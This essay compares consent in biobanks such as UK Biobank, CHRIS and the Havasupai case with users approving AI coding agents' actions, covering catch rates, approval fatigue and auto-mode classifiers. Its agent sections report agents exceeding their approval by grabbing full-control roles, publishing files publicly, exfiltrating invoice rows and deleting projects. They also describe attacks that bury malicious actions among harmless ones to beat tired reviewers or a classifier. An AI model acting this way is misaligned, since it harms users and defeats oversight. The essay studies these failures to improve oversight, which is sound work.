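Somebody who relies on an approval wants to know how likely an approved action is to be harmful, and they can't read that off the catch rate alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the answer:

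P(harmful | approved) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the share of proposals that are harmful, m is the share of harmful proposals the approver lets through, and b is the share of benign proposals the approver lets through.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are harmful and the other 9,900 are benign. An approver with the same approval rates as the volunteers with the plain prompt would approve 55 of the harmful ones and 9,075 of the benign ones, so 0.60% of the 9,130 approved actions would be harmful. The table repeats the calculation for the ledger and for Anthropic's testers. The testers' row assumes that they approved 97% of benign commands, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users approve in everyday work.

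| Approver | Harmful actions approved | Benign actions approved | Benign actions refused | Harmful share of what was approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who approves everything | 100 | 9,900 | 0 | 1.00% |
| Anthropic's testers | 86 | 9,603 | 297 | 0.89% |
| Volunteers with the plain prompt | 55 | 9,075 | 825 | 0.60% |
| Volunteers with the ledger | 24 | 8,498 | 1,402 | 0.28% |

Approval from someone like Anthropic's testers is therefore almost no evidence that a command is safe, since it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.89%. Approval with the ledger cuts the risk by nearly three-quarters. As long as harmful proposals are rare, an approval multiplies the risk by about m/b, whatever the exact starting risk. That factor is 0.89 for the testers, 0.60 for the plain prompt and 0.28 for the ledger.

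Small risks add up when an agent takes many actions. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 approved actions is harmful is 83% with the testers' catch rate, 70% with the plain prompt and 43% with the ledger. With no approver, it would be 87%.

Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger stops about 31 more harmful actions but also 577 more benign ones, or roughly 19 benign refusals for each extra harm prevented. That is worthwhile if the harm is a leaked customer list and a refusal wastes a minute, but not if the harm is an untidy folder. The ratio is uncertain because benign approvals under the two prompts differed by only 7 decisions out of 120.

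A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it assumes people would do equally well if only 1 in 100 proposals were harmful, when half were in the ledger experiment. People searching images usually miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. The ledger's users approved 24% of the harmful proposals. If rarity only doubled that rate, and nothing else changed, 0.57% of the proposals they approved would be harmful, about the same as the table gives for the plain prompt.

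Rarity may not affect people who approve AI agents' actions as badly. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that people miss rare targets mainly because they start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In several experiments, this happened only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Users who approve commands seldom get such feedback, and reading a command is rather different from looking for a knife in an X-ray image. But Anthropic's testers, who faced just one dangerous command per session, caught it far less often than the volunteers who saw a harmful proposal half the time. The rarity of dangerous commands is probably part of the reason the testers did worse.

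One remedy is to plant fake harmful proposals, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest for testing approvers, so that harmful proposals are less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in displays, only 10% of which contained a T. Adding extra displays that contained a T, and pointing it out afterwards, helped the students find more of the real ones, with hardly any more false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the improvement depended on how often the planted letter matched the real one. If the same holds for approvers, a firm that plants only dangerous delete commands will help its staff spot deletions but not other harmful actions, such as an agent emailing the customer list to a stranger.

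## Whether asking again informs people or tires them

Frequent requests for approval give people more chances to refuse, but people may read each one less carefully. The evidence comes from biobanks, which may ask a donor again after ten years, and from coding agents, which may ask a user again after ten seconds.

### What donors did when researchers asked again

Adult Changes in Thought (ACT), a US study of ageing, had to ask its participants before putting their data in a federal database. Ludman and colleagues described the outcome in their 2010 paper *Glad You Asked*. The researchers contacted 1,340 people. According to Wallace and colleagues, 86% agreed, 11% declined and the rest were ineligible.

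Trinidad et al., in *Research Practice and Participant Preferences*, report that 90% of 365 people who had agreed thought it was important that the researchers had asked them. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* reports that two-thirds of respondents objected to a study only notifying people, and 40% objected to an opt-out, which counts silence as agreement. But the survey covered only people who had said yes, so it can't show how the 152 who said no felt about being asked.

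Wallace and colleagues collected several other cases, and most people agreed in all of them.

| Study | What the researchers wanted to add | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, United States | Deposit in a federal database | 1,340 | 86% agreed, 11% declined |
| Prostate cancer project, UK (larger of two sites) | Research on any disease, not only cancer | 313 | 86% agreed, 14% declined |
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, UK | Uses that the first consent hadn't explained well | 224 | 88% agreed, or someone agreed for them |
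| MONICA, an international heart study | Genetic research on stored blood | 1,409 | 93% agreed to academic research, 91% to commercial |
| HUNT, Norway | Research on how genes function | 61,426 | 1.9% withdrew |

HUNT's figure is hard to compare with the others because its researchers seem to have counted everyone who didn't withdraw as staying in, including people who never read the letter.

Studies also lose participants when they ask again. ACT lost 14% and MONICA 13%, partly because some people never replied. If a study asked again every five years and lost 13% each time, it would have 57% of its participants left after four rounds. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since the people most likely to refuse would leave in the first round. But ACT had stayed in touch with its participants, and a biobank that hasn't written to anyone for ten years might lose more.

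A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the request informed anyone, and none of these figures measures what people understood about the new use. Wallace and colleagues wonder whether people agree partly because somebody took the trouble to ask. Among cancer patients who had given tissue, 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money, and about 52% said it would make them feel respected and involved, so at least one in ten must have thought both.

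People seem to care more about who uses their samples than about which disease the research concerns. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58% of volunteers would let the same researcher use their DNA for more work on the same disease without contacting them. This fell to 44% for a different disease, and to 31% for a different investigator working on the original disease. The questions were hypothetical, and Wallace and colleagues note that people tend to be stricter in hypothetical cases than in real ones. The order of these results can still help a biobank decide which changes to ask about.

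Wallace and colleagues left out children who enrolled on a parent's decision and have since grown up. The case for asking them is stronger than for any adult donor, because they have never given consent themselves. *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan* describes a 2023 survey of 41 biobanks, covering re-consent and the handling of children's samples. Such a survey can show which biobanks contact these young adults, but their decisions matter more. If a third of them refused, parents' consent would look like a poor guide to what their children want.

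### Donors who can change their minds at any time

CHRIS, a health study of 13,393 adults in a rural district of northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. Participants can log in or telephone to change their choices about data sharing, what happens to their samples after death, and which results they are told. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22 people, or about one in 600, changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. The median change came 18 days after consent.

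Participants in a 2014 survey nevertheless said they valued being able to change their choices. People can value an option they never use, such as a fire escape. But it's unclear whether the other participants were content or had forgotten that the website existed. Mascalzoni and colleagues run the study themselves and did no formal evaluation.

An Australian project gives better evidence on what makes people use such a system. It offered genetic screening to couples who might have children, and adapted CTRL, an online tool for dynamic consent. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,212 participants. An optional page asked them ten questions about future research, such as whether companies could use their samples. Only 23.5% answered any of the questions, and the rest gave broad consent on another page.

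Most people who didn't answer never opened the optional page, which they had to find on a dashboard. When the same questions came up during enrolment, 75 of 86 people answered, and so did all 132 people in a pilot who had staff beside them. Whether people answered therefore seems to have depended more on where the page appeared than on how much they cared.

In the pilot, where nobody skipped the questions, 69% of answers were "yes", compared with 66% across everyone who answered. So the people who skipped the page would probably have withheld permission about as often as those who opened it. Only 34% of those who answered would let companies use their samples, and many of the people who skipped the page may have similar objections even though they gave broad consent.

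Among people who answered through the website, 6.7% later changed an answer, and most changes came within an hour. Across the whole project, 80% of changes replaced "unsure" with a yes or a no, and only 14% switched between yes and no. Haas and colleagues also cite RUDY, a study of rare bone and muscle diseases, as evidence that choices about sharing stay stable.

Two events prompted more changes than usual. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people changed their answers. Another 43 did so after an email warned everyone that the website would soon close. That is only about 1% of those who had answered, but two large data breaches in the national news prompted just one person to make a change. A direct message with a deadline apparently leads more people to change their answers than a general reason to worry does.

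Donors on these platforms rarely had to answer anything, so the results can't show whether frequent requests would tire them. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* reports mixed effects on people's engagement and decisions. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, a working group considered the evidence too weak to recommend wide adoption and feared that researchers would avoid cells from donors who might change their minds.

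### Agents that ask all day

Trinidad et al. find it unsurprising that 86% of ACT participants agreed, because the participants trusted the researchers and had few worries about privacy. Anthropic attributes Claude Code users' 97% approval rate for prompts partly to habit. Either explanation may be right, but the rates alone don't show why people agreed.

Fatigue is more plausible with AI agents because they request approval so often. Anthropic says developers face prompts for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day. Sixty-two percent of users have avoided some prompts by using bypass mode or choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command. In June 2026, about half had a standing rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these choices are sensible, since nobody needs to approve the same test suite forty times,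 but a rule that allows any Python command can also let through commands the user has never reviewed.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

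People probably overstate their own care in surveys, but the answers suggest that they pay more attention to some requests than others instead of simply losing attention. In the survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so for requests they didn't expect.

Switching off approval can cause obvious damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts automatic approval as a contributing cause in 80 of its 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In one, a user turned off delete protection so an agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

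Keeping approval prompts on doesn't guarantee better results. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because users may choose manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

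*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to show how extra requests could make an agent less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds its capacity. Each further request makes it two percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous actions when it was sent 64% of 125 coding actions, and 57% when it was sent all of them.

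An attacker could exploit the same weakness. When the simulated system sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who buried a malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. The attack failed when the system sent only 26% of them for review.

No people took part in the simulation, and its main result follows from the assumption about fatigue, as the paper acknowledges. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, as Anthropic's testers showed. The simulation is a good reason to test for a limit on how many requests are useful, but a firm can't use it to find that limit.

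### Dividing a fixed amount of attention

Before people consent, CHRIS shows them a nine-minute film and an assistant spends about five more minutes explaining the project, according to *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study*. Even if CHRIS repeated both every year, a donor would spend only about 14 minutes a year on them. A developer who answered 100 plain prompts each working day, at 16 seconds each, would spend about 100 hours a year.

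Few people will spend that long, so suppose a developer gives approvals a fixed 20 minutes a day. If B is the time available and n is the number of requests, each request gets an average of

t = B / n

The next table compares the result with times from experiments by Hossain and colleagues and Yan.

| Requests a day | Average time for each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 minutes | Slightly longer than the CHRIS film |
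| 36 | 33 seconds | Median time with Hossain and colleagues' ledger |
| 74 | 16 seconds | Median time with their plain prompt |
| 150 | 8 seconds | Average time when Yan's participants approved every action |
| 400 | 3 seconds | Less than half the time Yan's participants took |

A developer with more than about 36 requests a day therefore can't use the ledger properly within 20 minutes, however well somebody designed it.

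People can spend more time on some requests than on others. A developer with 20 minutes for 100 requests could spend 2 seconds on each of 90 routine ones and have 1 minute 42 seconds for each of the other 10. But this works only if the developer can tell at a glance which 10 matter. The prompt to send the invoice report to the auditor looked routine, so it would probably get 2 seconds.

Software could sort the requests and pass on only the 10. If those 10 contained half of the harmful actions, the approver's catch rate would have to double to prevent as much harm as before, because the other half would go ahead unseen. If they contained 90%, the catch rate would have to rise by only a ninth. Cutting requests is therefore a good idea only when the sorting is accurate or another check covers the actions the approver doesn't see.

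Some evidence also suggests that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model handled 8 harmless actions and people decided on the other 10. They approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who decided on all 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so people might still tire at 100 or 200. But the result suggests that a team already getting only a few prompts a day would gain little by removing more.

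### Why users reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts, perhaps because they read plans more closely. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the job, and there are fewer plans than prompts. But in He and colleagues' experiment, most people trusted flawed plans, even when they could edit them. People may well spend longer on a plan without being much better at finding its flaws.

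Plans also leave more room for preference. A user may want a different payment library or a smaller change, but will have little opinion about "run the test suite". Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one. Someone who sends every plan back once and then accepts the second version has a rejection rate of 50%, even if none of the plans was dangerous.

Most prompts are probably for harmless actions. Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action refused about 27% of their prompts, because 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. People evidently do refuse individual actions when more of them are objectionable.

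Users who pay very different amounts of attention could also produce the 3% figure. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful. A careful user who rejects 90% of the harmful prompts and 2.1% of the others rejects about 3% overall. So does a careless user who rejects 14% of the harmful prompts and 2.9% of the others.

An apparent fall in refusals does point towards fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure, in which users approved 93% of prompts, so refusals have apparently fallen from 7% to 3%. Standing rules should have raised the refusal rate, because they remove prompts that users would always approve and leave the more doubtful ones. However, the agents may have improved, and the two figures may cover different kinds of user.

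Users' preferences and harmless prompts probably explain most of the gap between plans and prompts. Many users read prompts carelessly, but the good evidence for that comes from planted dangerous commands, not from the 3%. Anthropic could learn more by checking whether what users type after rejecting a plan expresses a preference, such as "Use the library we already have", or catches a mistake, such as "that would email real customers".

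### Which requests seem worth repeating

A biobank should probably ask again when a new kind of organization wants access, or when a child donor grows up. It should ask donors directly, because an optional page mostly reaches people who look for it. Asking about every study seems excessive, but telling donors about studies needn't be, since 57.5% of those who answered in the Australian project wanted to be told whenever someone shared their information. A notice doesn't require a decision, so it should take donors less effort than a request.

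An agent should ask again before it does something irreversible that the user hasn't specifically approved, or sends data to someone new. For changes it can undo, one review at the end seems better than dozens along the way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the system held the changes for the user. On 112 routine tasks, it also needed fewer answers from users, with the same 99% success rate. Whether people would spot the damage in a long final list is an open question.

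Permissions should also end with the job they were granted for. The user who lost 90% of a project had a good reason to allow deletion while the agent cleared out duplicates, but no reason to keep allowing it afterwards.

A randomized trial could test most of this for agents. Developers would work on their own projects for several weeks. One group would review every action outside the sandbox, and the other would review only irreversible actions and those involving new recipients. Both groups would see the same fake dangerous requests, equally rarely. The researchers would also have to plant dangerous actions that the second group wouldn't be asked to review, and count each one that got through as a miss. Otherwise, asking less would look safer than it is. If each developer saw one fake request, the trial would need about 120 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise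 in the catch rate from 15% to 30%.

For biobanks, a trial could start when a company first seeks access to stored samples. The biobank would randomly assign donors to receive a question they must answer, a letter with an opt-out, or only a newsletter. A month later, researchers would ask all the donors what they understood about the change and whether they minded it. For each method, they would count the donors who remained in research they objected to and the willing donors who were excluded because they didn't reply. The biobank could withhold the company's access until the trial ended, so that the company didn't use anyone's sample against their wishes in the meantime.

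## Whether those given a broad approval keep within it

Someone who gives one broad approval has to rely on other people to respect its terms until they ask again. The system of governance a donor has consented to can fail her in three ways. The people who run it may stretch the terms to cover research she never meant to allow. They may respect the terms but fail to make researchers respect them. Or the rules and the people in charge may change after she has signed. A clearer consent form makes the terms harder to stretch, but it doesn't stop researchers from breaking them, for example by lending a colleague a password.

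### Blood given for diabetes research

The Havasupai, a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, have a very high rate of diabetes. In the early 1990s, members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the hope of finding out why. The consent form was much broader, describing a project to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", as Amy Harmon reported in The New York Times in *Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA* (2010).

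Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestry. The ancestry research supported the theory that the tribe's forebears had migrated from Asia, whereas the Havasupai traditionally believe that they originated in the canyon. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's talk at the university about research on the samples and asked him whether he had permission.

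The tribe sued, and in April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the remaining blood and give the tribe other help. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, still defended it as good science. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the consent covered the later studies.

Schizophrenia is a behavioural disorder, so the wording of the form covered it. But if the members thought they were agreeing to diabetes research, then on Millum and Bromwich's account they and the researchers never shared an understanding of anything wider, so the permission didn't extend to schizophrenia. The ancestry research is an easier case because a people's origins aren't a disorder, so neither the form nor the members' understanding covered it.

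A committee that checked each study against the consent form would have stopped the ancestry research, but it might well have passed the schizophrenia research. A tribal representative would probably have questioned both. The representative could also have spoken for members who never gave blood, since findings about inbreeding and ancestry concern the whole tribe and no donor can accept them for everyone.

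The case is an imperfect test of consent for governance, because the researchers seem to have offered members a broad purpose without describing a system for deciding what fell within it. But it shows what can go wrong when the people who want to use a sample also decide what the consent covers. The tribe learned of the problem about a decade late, because one member happened to attend a talk. A lack of complaints about a biobank may therefore mean only that its donors don't know what it is doing.

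### How UK Biobank's data ended up for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 suspicious listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer records of individual donors. One seller advertised data on all 500,000 donors, including diagnoses. The records contained no names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

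UK Biobank's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and this account comes from the committee's report, published in June (UK Biobank, 2026). UK Biobank had approved research projects at the hospitals involved, and the sellers hadn't hacked anything. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, the lead researcher said that a postgraduate outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital said the same of a temporary employee. In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing matched a project at one hospital while the dataset matched a project at another, and nobody has explained why. The committee admits that it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and could verify little.

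When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended. In 2021 it opened an online platform where researchers could analyse the data without downloading it, and from mid-2024 it required nearly all new projects to work there. The platform blocked downloads of UK Biobank's own files, but researchers still needed to export their results, so someone could copy donors' records into a new file and export it as results. The agent in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much the same when it copied raw invoice rows into an ordinary-looking report.

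UK Biobank's rules and training forbade this, but nobody checked the files. In March 2026, a month before the breach, the privacy campaign group medConfidential said in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to lack such a check. UK Biobank already knew this, and in 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, that researchers wouldn't get family doctors' records through the platform until it could check what they took out. It was buying an automated system because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, a serious expense for a charity. But although it had accepted that one kind of health record needed this protection, it let thousands of researchers use other kinds without it in the meantime.

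The platform also could not protect data that had already been downloaded. UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data, and about 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted it. Researchers had also accidentally posted donors' data on public code-sharing sites. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* mentions at least 80 legal takedown notices over such mistakes.

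The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. UK Biobank should:

- report serious incidents to its board within 24 hours
- be able to email or write to every donor on the same day
- commission an outside review of the security of its systems
- review how researchers get access, and consider tougher sanctions
- set up a security team that actively looks for misuse
- make researchers delete downloaded data, and audit whether they have
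- check everything that leaves the platform, by hand at first
- commission research into how easily someone could identify donors from the data
- reconsider how much risk of exposing data the board will accept.

Checking exports should help most, because it works even if a researcher breaks their word. But a checker can miss records that someone has hidden among genuine results, so the committee seems overconfident in saying that checks should make a breach like this one impossible. The committee itself warns that an AI model trained on donors' records might later reproduce them, so a researcher who exported the model could be exporting the records too.

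Better detection may matter almost as much. Neither UK Biobank's staff nor the company it pays to look for its data online had noticed the listings. An independent expert who advised the committee thought that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email. UK Biobank says it knows of no donor who has been identified against their will, but its failure to notice the listings makes that less reassuring.

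### Why so few donors left

Between 28 April and 7 May, UK Biobank emailed or wrote to about 425,000 donors so that, according to the committee, they could make an informed decision about staying in the study. Rory Collins, the chief executive, had published a message on 23 April. In it he apologised and assured donors that their identifying information was safe, but he didn't mention that they could withdraw.

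By 22 May, 276 people had asked to leave. Of these, 158 had confirmed, 9 had changed their minds and 109 had yet to decide. The confirmed withdrawals were about one in 2,700 of the people contacted. If all the undecided had also left, the figure would have been about one in 1,600.

These are tiny proportions, but donors hardly ever withdraw from UK Biobank. About 2,000 had left completely since recruitment began in 2006, or a little over 100 a year, so the breach led to roughly a year's worth of withdrawals in a month. According to the committee, earlier reports about insurance companies using the data led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China using it led to 166. UK Biobank's rules allow approved researchers in China to use the data, yet those reports led to slightly more withdrawals than the breach had by late May, so withdrawals are evidently a poor measure of how badly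 a biobank has behaved.

The low number shows that very few donors were upset enough to leave at once. It is slightly stronger evidence than silence from donors who had forgotten about the study, because UK Biobank had just reminded them that they were in it. But it doesn't show that the others were satisfied. Some won't have read the letter. Others may have been angry but seen no point in leaving, because withdrawing can't retrieve a copy that someone has already taken. UK Biobank had also closed the platform, so donors had no urgent need to leave to stop new research. About 57,000 donors had died since joining and couldn't withdraw.

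Donors made 747 calls and sent 969 emails about the breach, roughly six calls or emails for every request to withdraw. The committee found that the timing of the news annoyed people most, particularly those who first heard it from the media. UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to tell donors before a minister told Parliament, and its computer systems couldn't prepare and send a mass email on the same day.

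UK Biobank could learn more by asking a random sample of donors whether they would join today, knowing what happened. The Australian project on dynamic consent found that people who ignore an optional page will usually answer a question when asked directly.

### A review by the people who ran the system

UK Biobank promised donors a "comprehensive and forensic" investigation. In *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential argued that it was neither. The committee interviewed seven executives and two donors in a single day and spoke to no other staff. UK Biobank's lawyer was the committee's secretary. The terms of reference covered only this incident and excluded more than 500 other occasions when, by medConfidential's count, donors' data had ended up online. The committee also didn't examine the case of Yale University, which Collins and a government minister had both publicly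 named as having broken the rules.

medConfidential wants UK Biobank's leaders to resign, and it says that they admit the figure of 500 only in private. It is also a little unfair about the scope of the review, since the committee did discuss data on code-sharing sites and made a recommendation about old downloads. But it didn't say how often donors' data had appeared in public, which donors would need to know to judge whether the breach was exceptional.

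The committee's membership is a bigger problem. Its chairman also chaired UK Biobank's Information Governance Committee, and another member chaired the committee that oversees researchers' access to the data. Both were therefore reviewing arrangements they had helped to run. The reviewing committee did criticise UK Biobank for being slow to tell its board and its donors, but it also concluded that the crisis procedures, which the Information Governance Committee had put in place, had mostly worked well.

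medConfidential's best point is about wording. UK Biobank says that it follows the Five Safes, a widely used set of principles for giving researchers access to data. One of them is "safe outputs", which the committee explained as meaning that UK Biobank reviews researchers' publications. In the official definition that medConfidential quotes, somebody must screen the outputs to make sure they don't disclose anything about individuals. This is the check that was missing. By loosening the definition, UK Biobank could say that it followed the principle without doing what the principle requires. A donor who had looked up the Five Safes before deciding to trust UK Biobank would have been misled.

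Outside bodies oversaw UK Biobank only from time to time. In 2025 auditors from NHS England found that its documents didn't mention its duty to report any data breach to them immediately. A research ethics committee had approved the biobank in 2021 and was due to review that approval in April 2026, the month of the breach. The committee had postponed the review for six months at UK Biobank's request, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026).

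Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that the breach shows the weakness of relying on a review before access. They would keep the existing reviews, but want governance to continue for as long as anyone holds the data, with institutions answerable for what happens to it and donors kept informed.

Their argument fits the facts well. UK Biobank could hardly have spotted a postgraduate who wasn't on the project, however carefully it vetted the hospitals. Making institutions answerable also gives them a reason to police their own staff. UK Biobank has banned whole hospitals, which is hard on colleagues who did nothing wrong but should make other hospitals take password sharing more seriously.

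The difficulty with oversight is that it can become expensive, as the figure of 80 staff shows. Inoue and Viberg Johansson say it should be proportionate. In April UK Biobank proposed a cheaper measure, a strict limit on the size of exported files, because a table of results is usually much smaller than the records used to produce it. But someone could still export a few hundred donors' records in a small file.

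The platform had been closed since 23 April, and UK Biobank at first told researchers to expect it back in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later told researchers that it would reopen in phases from September, with no downloads of results at first, then checks by hand, and automated checks by early 2027. The platform was still closed on 22 October, when he said that an independent security firm had confirmed it was secure but that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester, in *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), has invited its researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening". The long closure has held up the research that donors wanted to help, which is another way weak policing has let them down.

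### When the rules or the people in charge change

UK Biobank recruited all its donors between 2006 and 2010. When it opened to researchers, it gave each project only the data needed to answer a question stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017 its access committee began to allow exploratory research, in which scientists get a wider set of data and look for patterns. This stayed within the donors' consent, which covered health-related research in general. But it probably gave more people access to more of each donor's information, and a donor who had asked in 2010 how access worked would have got an answer that later became outdated.

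Legal responsibility for data can also pass from one body to another. *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (Digital Health, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the government said it would let UK Biobank's researchers use records from family doctors, and that NHS England took on legal responsibility for those records. In July, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) set out how the department expects publicly funded holders of genetic data to decide which applicants get access, including those from abroad.

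Neither change is obviously bad for donors. They had agreed to share their health records, and many would welcome stricter rules on access. New governors fail donors when they don't consider themselves bound by the old limits, or when nobody tells donors about the change. medConfidential says this has happened with family doctors' records, because the health service promised patients it would use one collection only for pandemic research, and other studies can now use it too.

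### Agents that do more than the user asked

A user who relies on automated checks to supervise an AI agent depends on a similar arrangement. The agent does the work, as researchers do for a biobank, and the company's classifier is meant to keep it within what the user wanted.

Agents sometimes exceed what they were approved to do. Anthropic describes three cases in which the classifier stopped an agent that Anthropic's staff were using. Someone asked one agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. Another couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A third tried to shut down processes on about two thousand parts of a computing cluster, and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some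 of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had meant.

These examples all show the classifier succeeding, and a company has good reason to publish its successes. Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto-mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged is more informative because it includes failures. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user had not requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

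The main weakness is that these are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. The figures therefore don't show which mode had more serious unrequested harm overall. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 300 of the auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would contain such harm, making auto mode slightly worse. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, the rate of harm under manual approval would be about 2.6 times as high as in auto mode.

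Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions it examined. With 100 in each group, the result would be about 6 sessions against 2, which could easily be chance, but with several thousand in each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but these aren't independent confirmations, because a session that counts at level 7 also counts at every lower level.

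The sample includes only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and firms with the most sensitive systems may be the least likely to agree.

To decide whether an agent went too far, the grading model has to work out what the user permitted, and Anthropic's classifier makes many of its mistakes on that same question. If both interpret "clean up" too broadly, the classifier will let the agent overwrite the project's history and the grader will record that the user asked for it. Such errors would make auto mode look better than it is. Anthropic could check for them by having people grade a sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each came from.

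The comparison is therefore weak evidence that automated checks keep agents within bounds better than users do. Stronger evidence comes from the test in which the classifier blocked far more planted commands than professional testers did. The flagged sessions do show that agents in real work cause serious harm that nobody asked for, under both automated checks and user approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

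The arrangement can also change much faster than a biobank's. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode for most individual and team users who hadn't chosen another setting, and in October it said it would do the same in most of its other apps. It told users about the new default with a notice in the program, which is better than nothing, though people click through notices too. Auto mode also ignores a user's standing rule if the rule is broad enough to allow almost any command. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the company has overridden the user's own instructions about what to allow.

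### Who checks the automated checks

Anthropic paid for outside testing before it changed the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work to see which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to be hard to catch, so the classifier probably misses a smaller share of ordinary mistakes.

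On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. An update can introduce new weaknesses even when it improves the classifier overall. Someone who had learned the old version's weaknesses would be partly wrong about the new one's, so outside tests need repeating whenever the classifier changes.

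In late 2026 both companies gave outside evaluators longer access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access much like that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

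This is much more independent than UK Biobank's review, since none of the assessors helped to run what they are assessing. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates their independence. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas these assessors are there because the companies agreed to have them. An assessor who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked.

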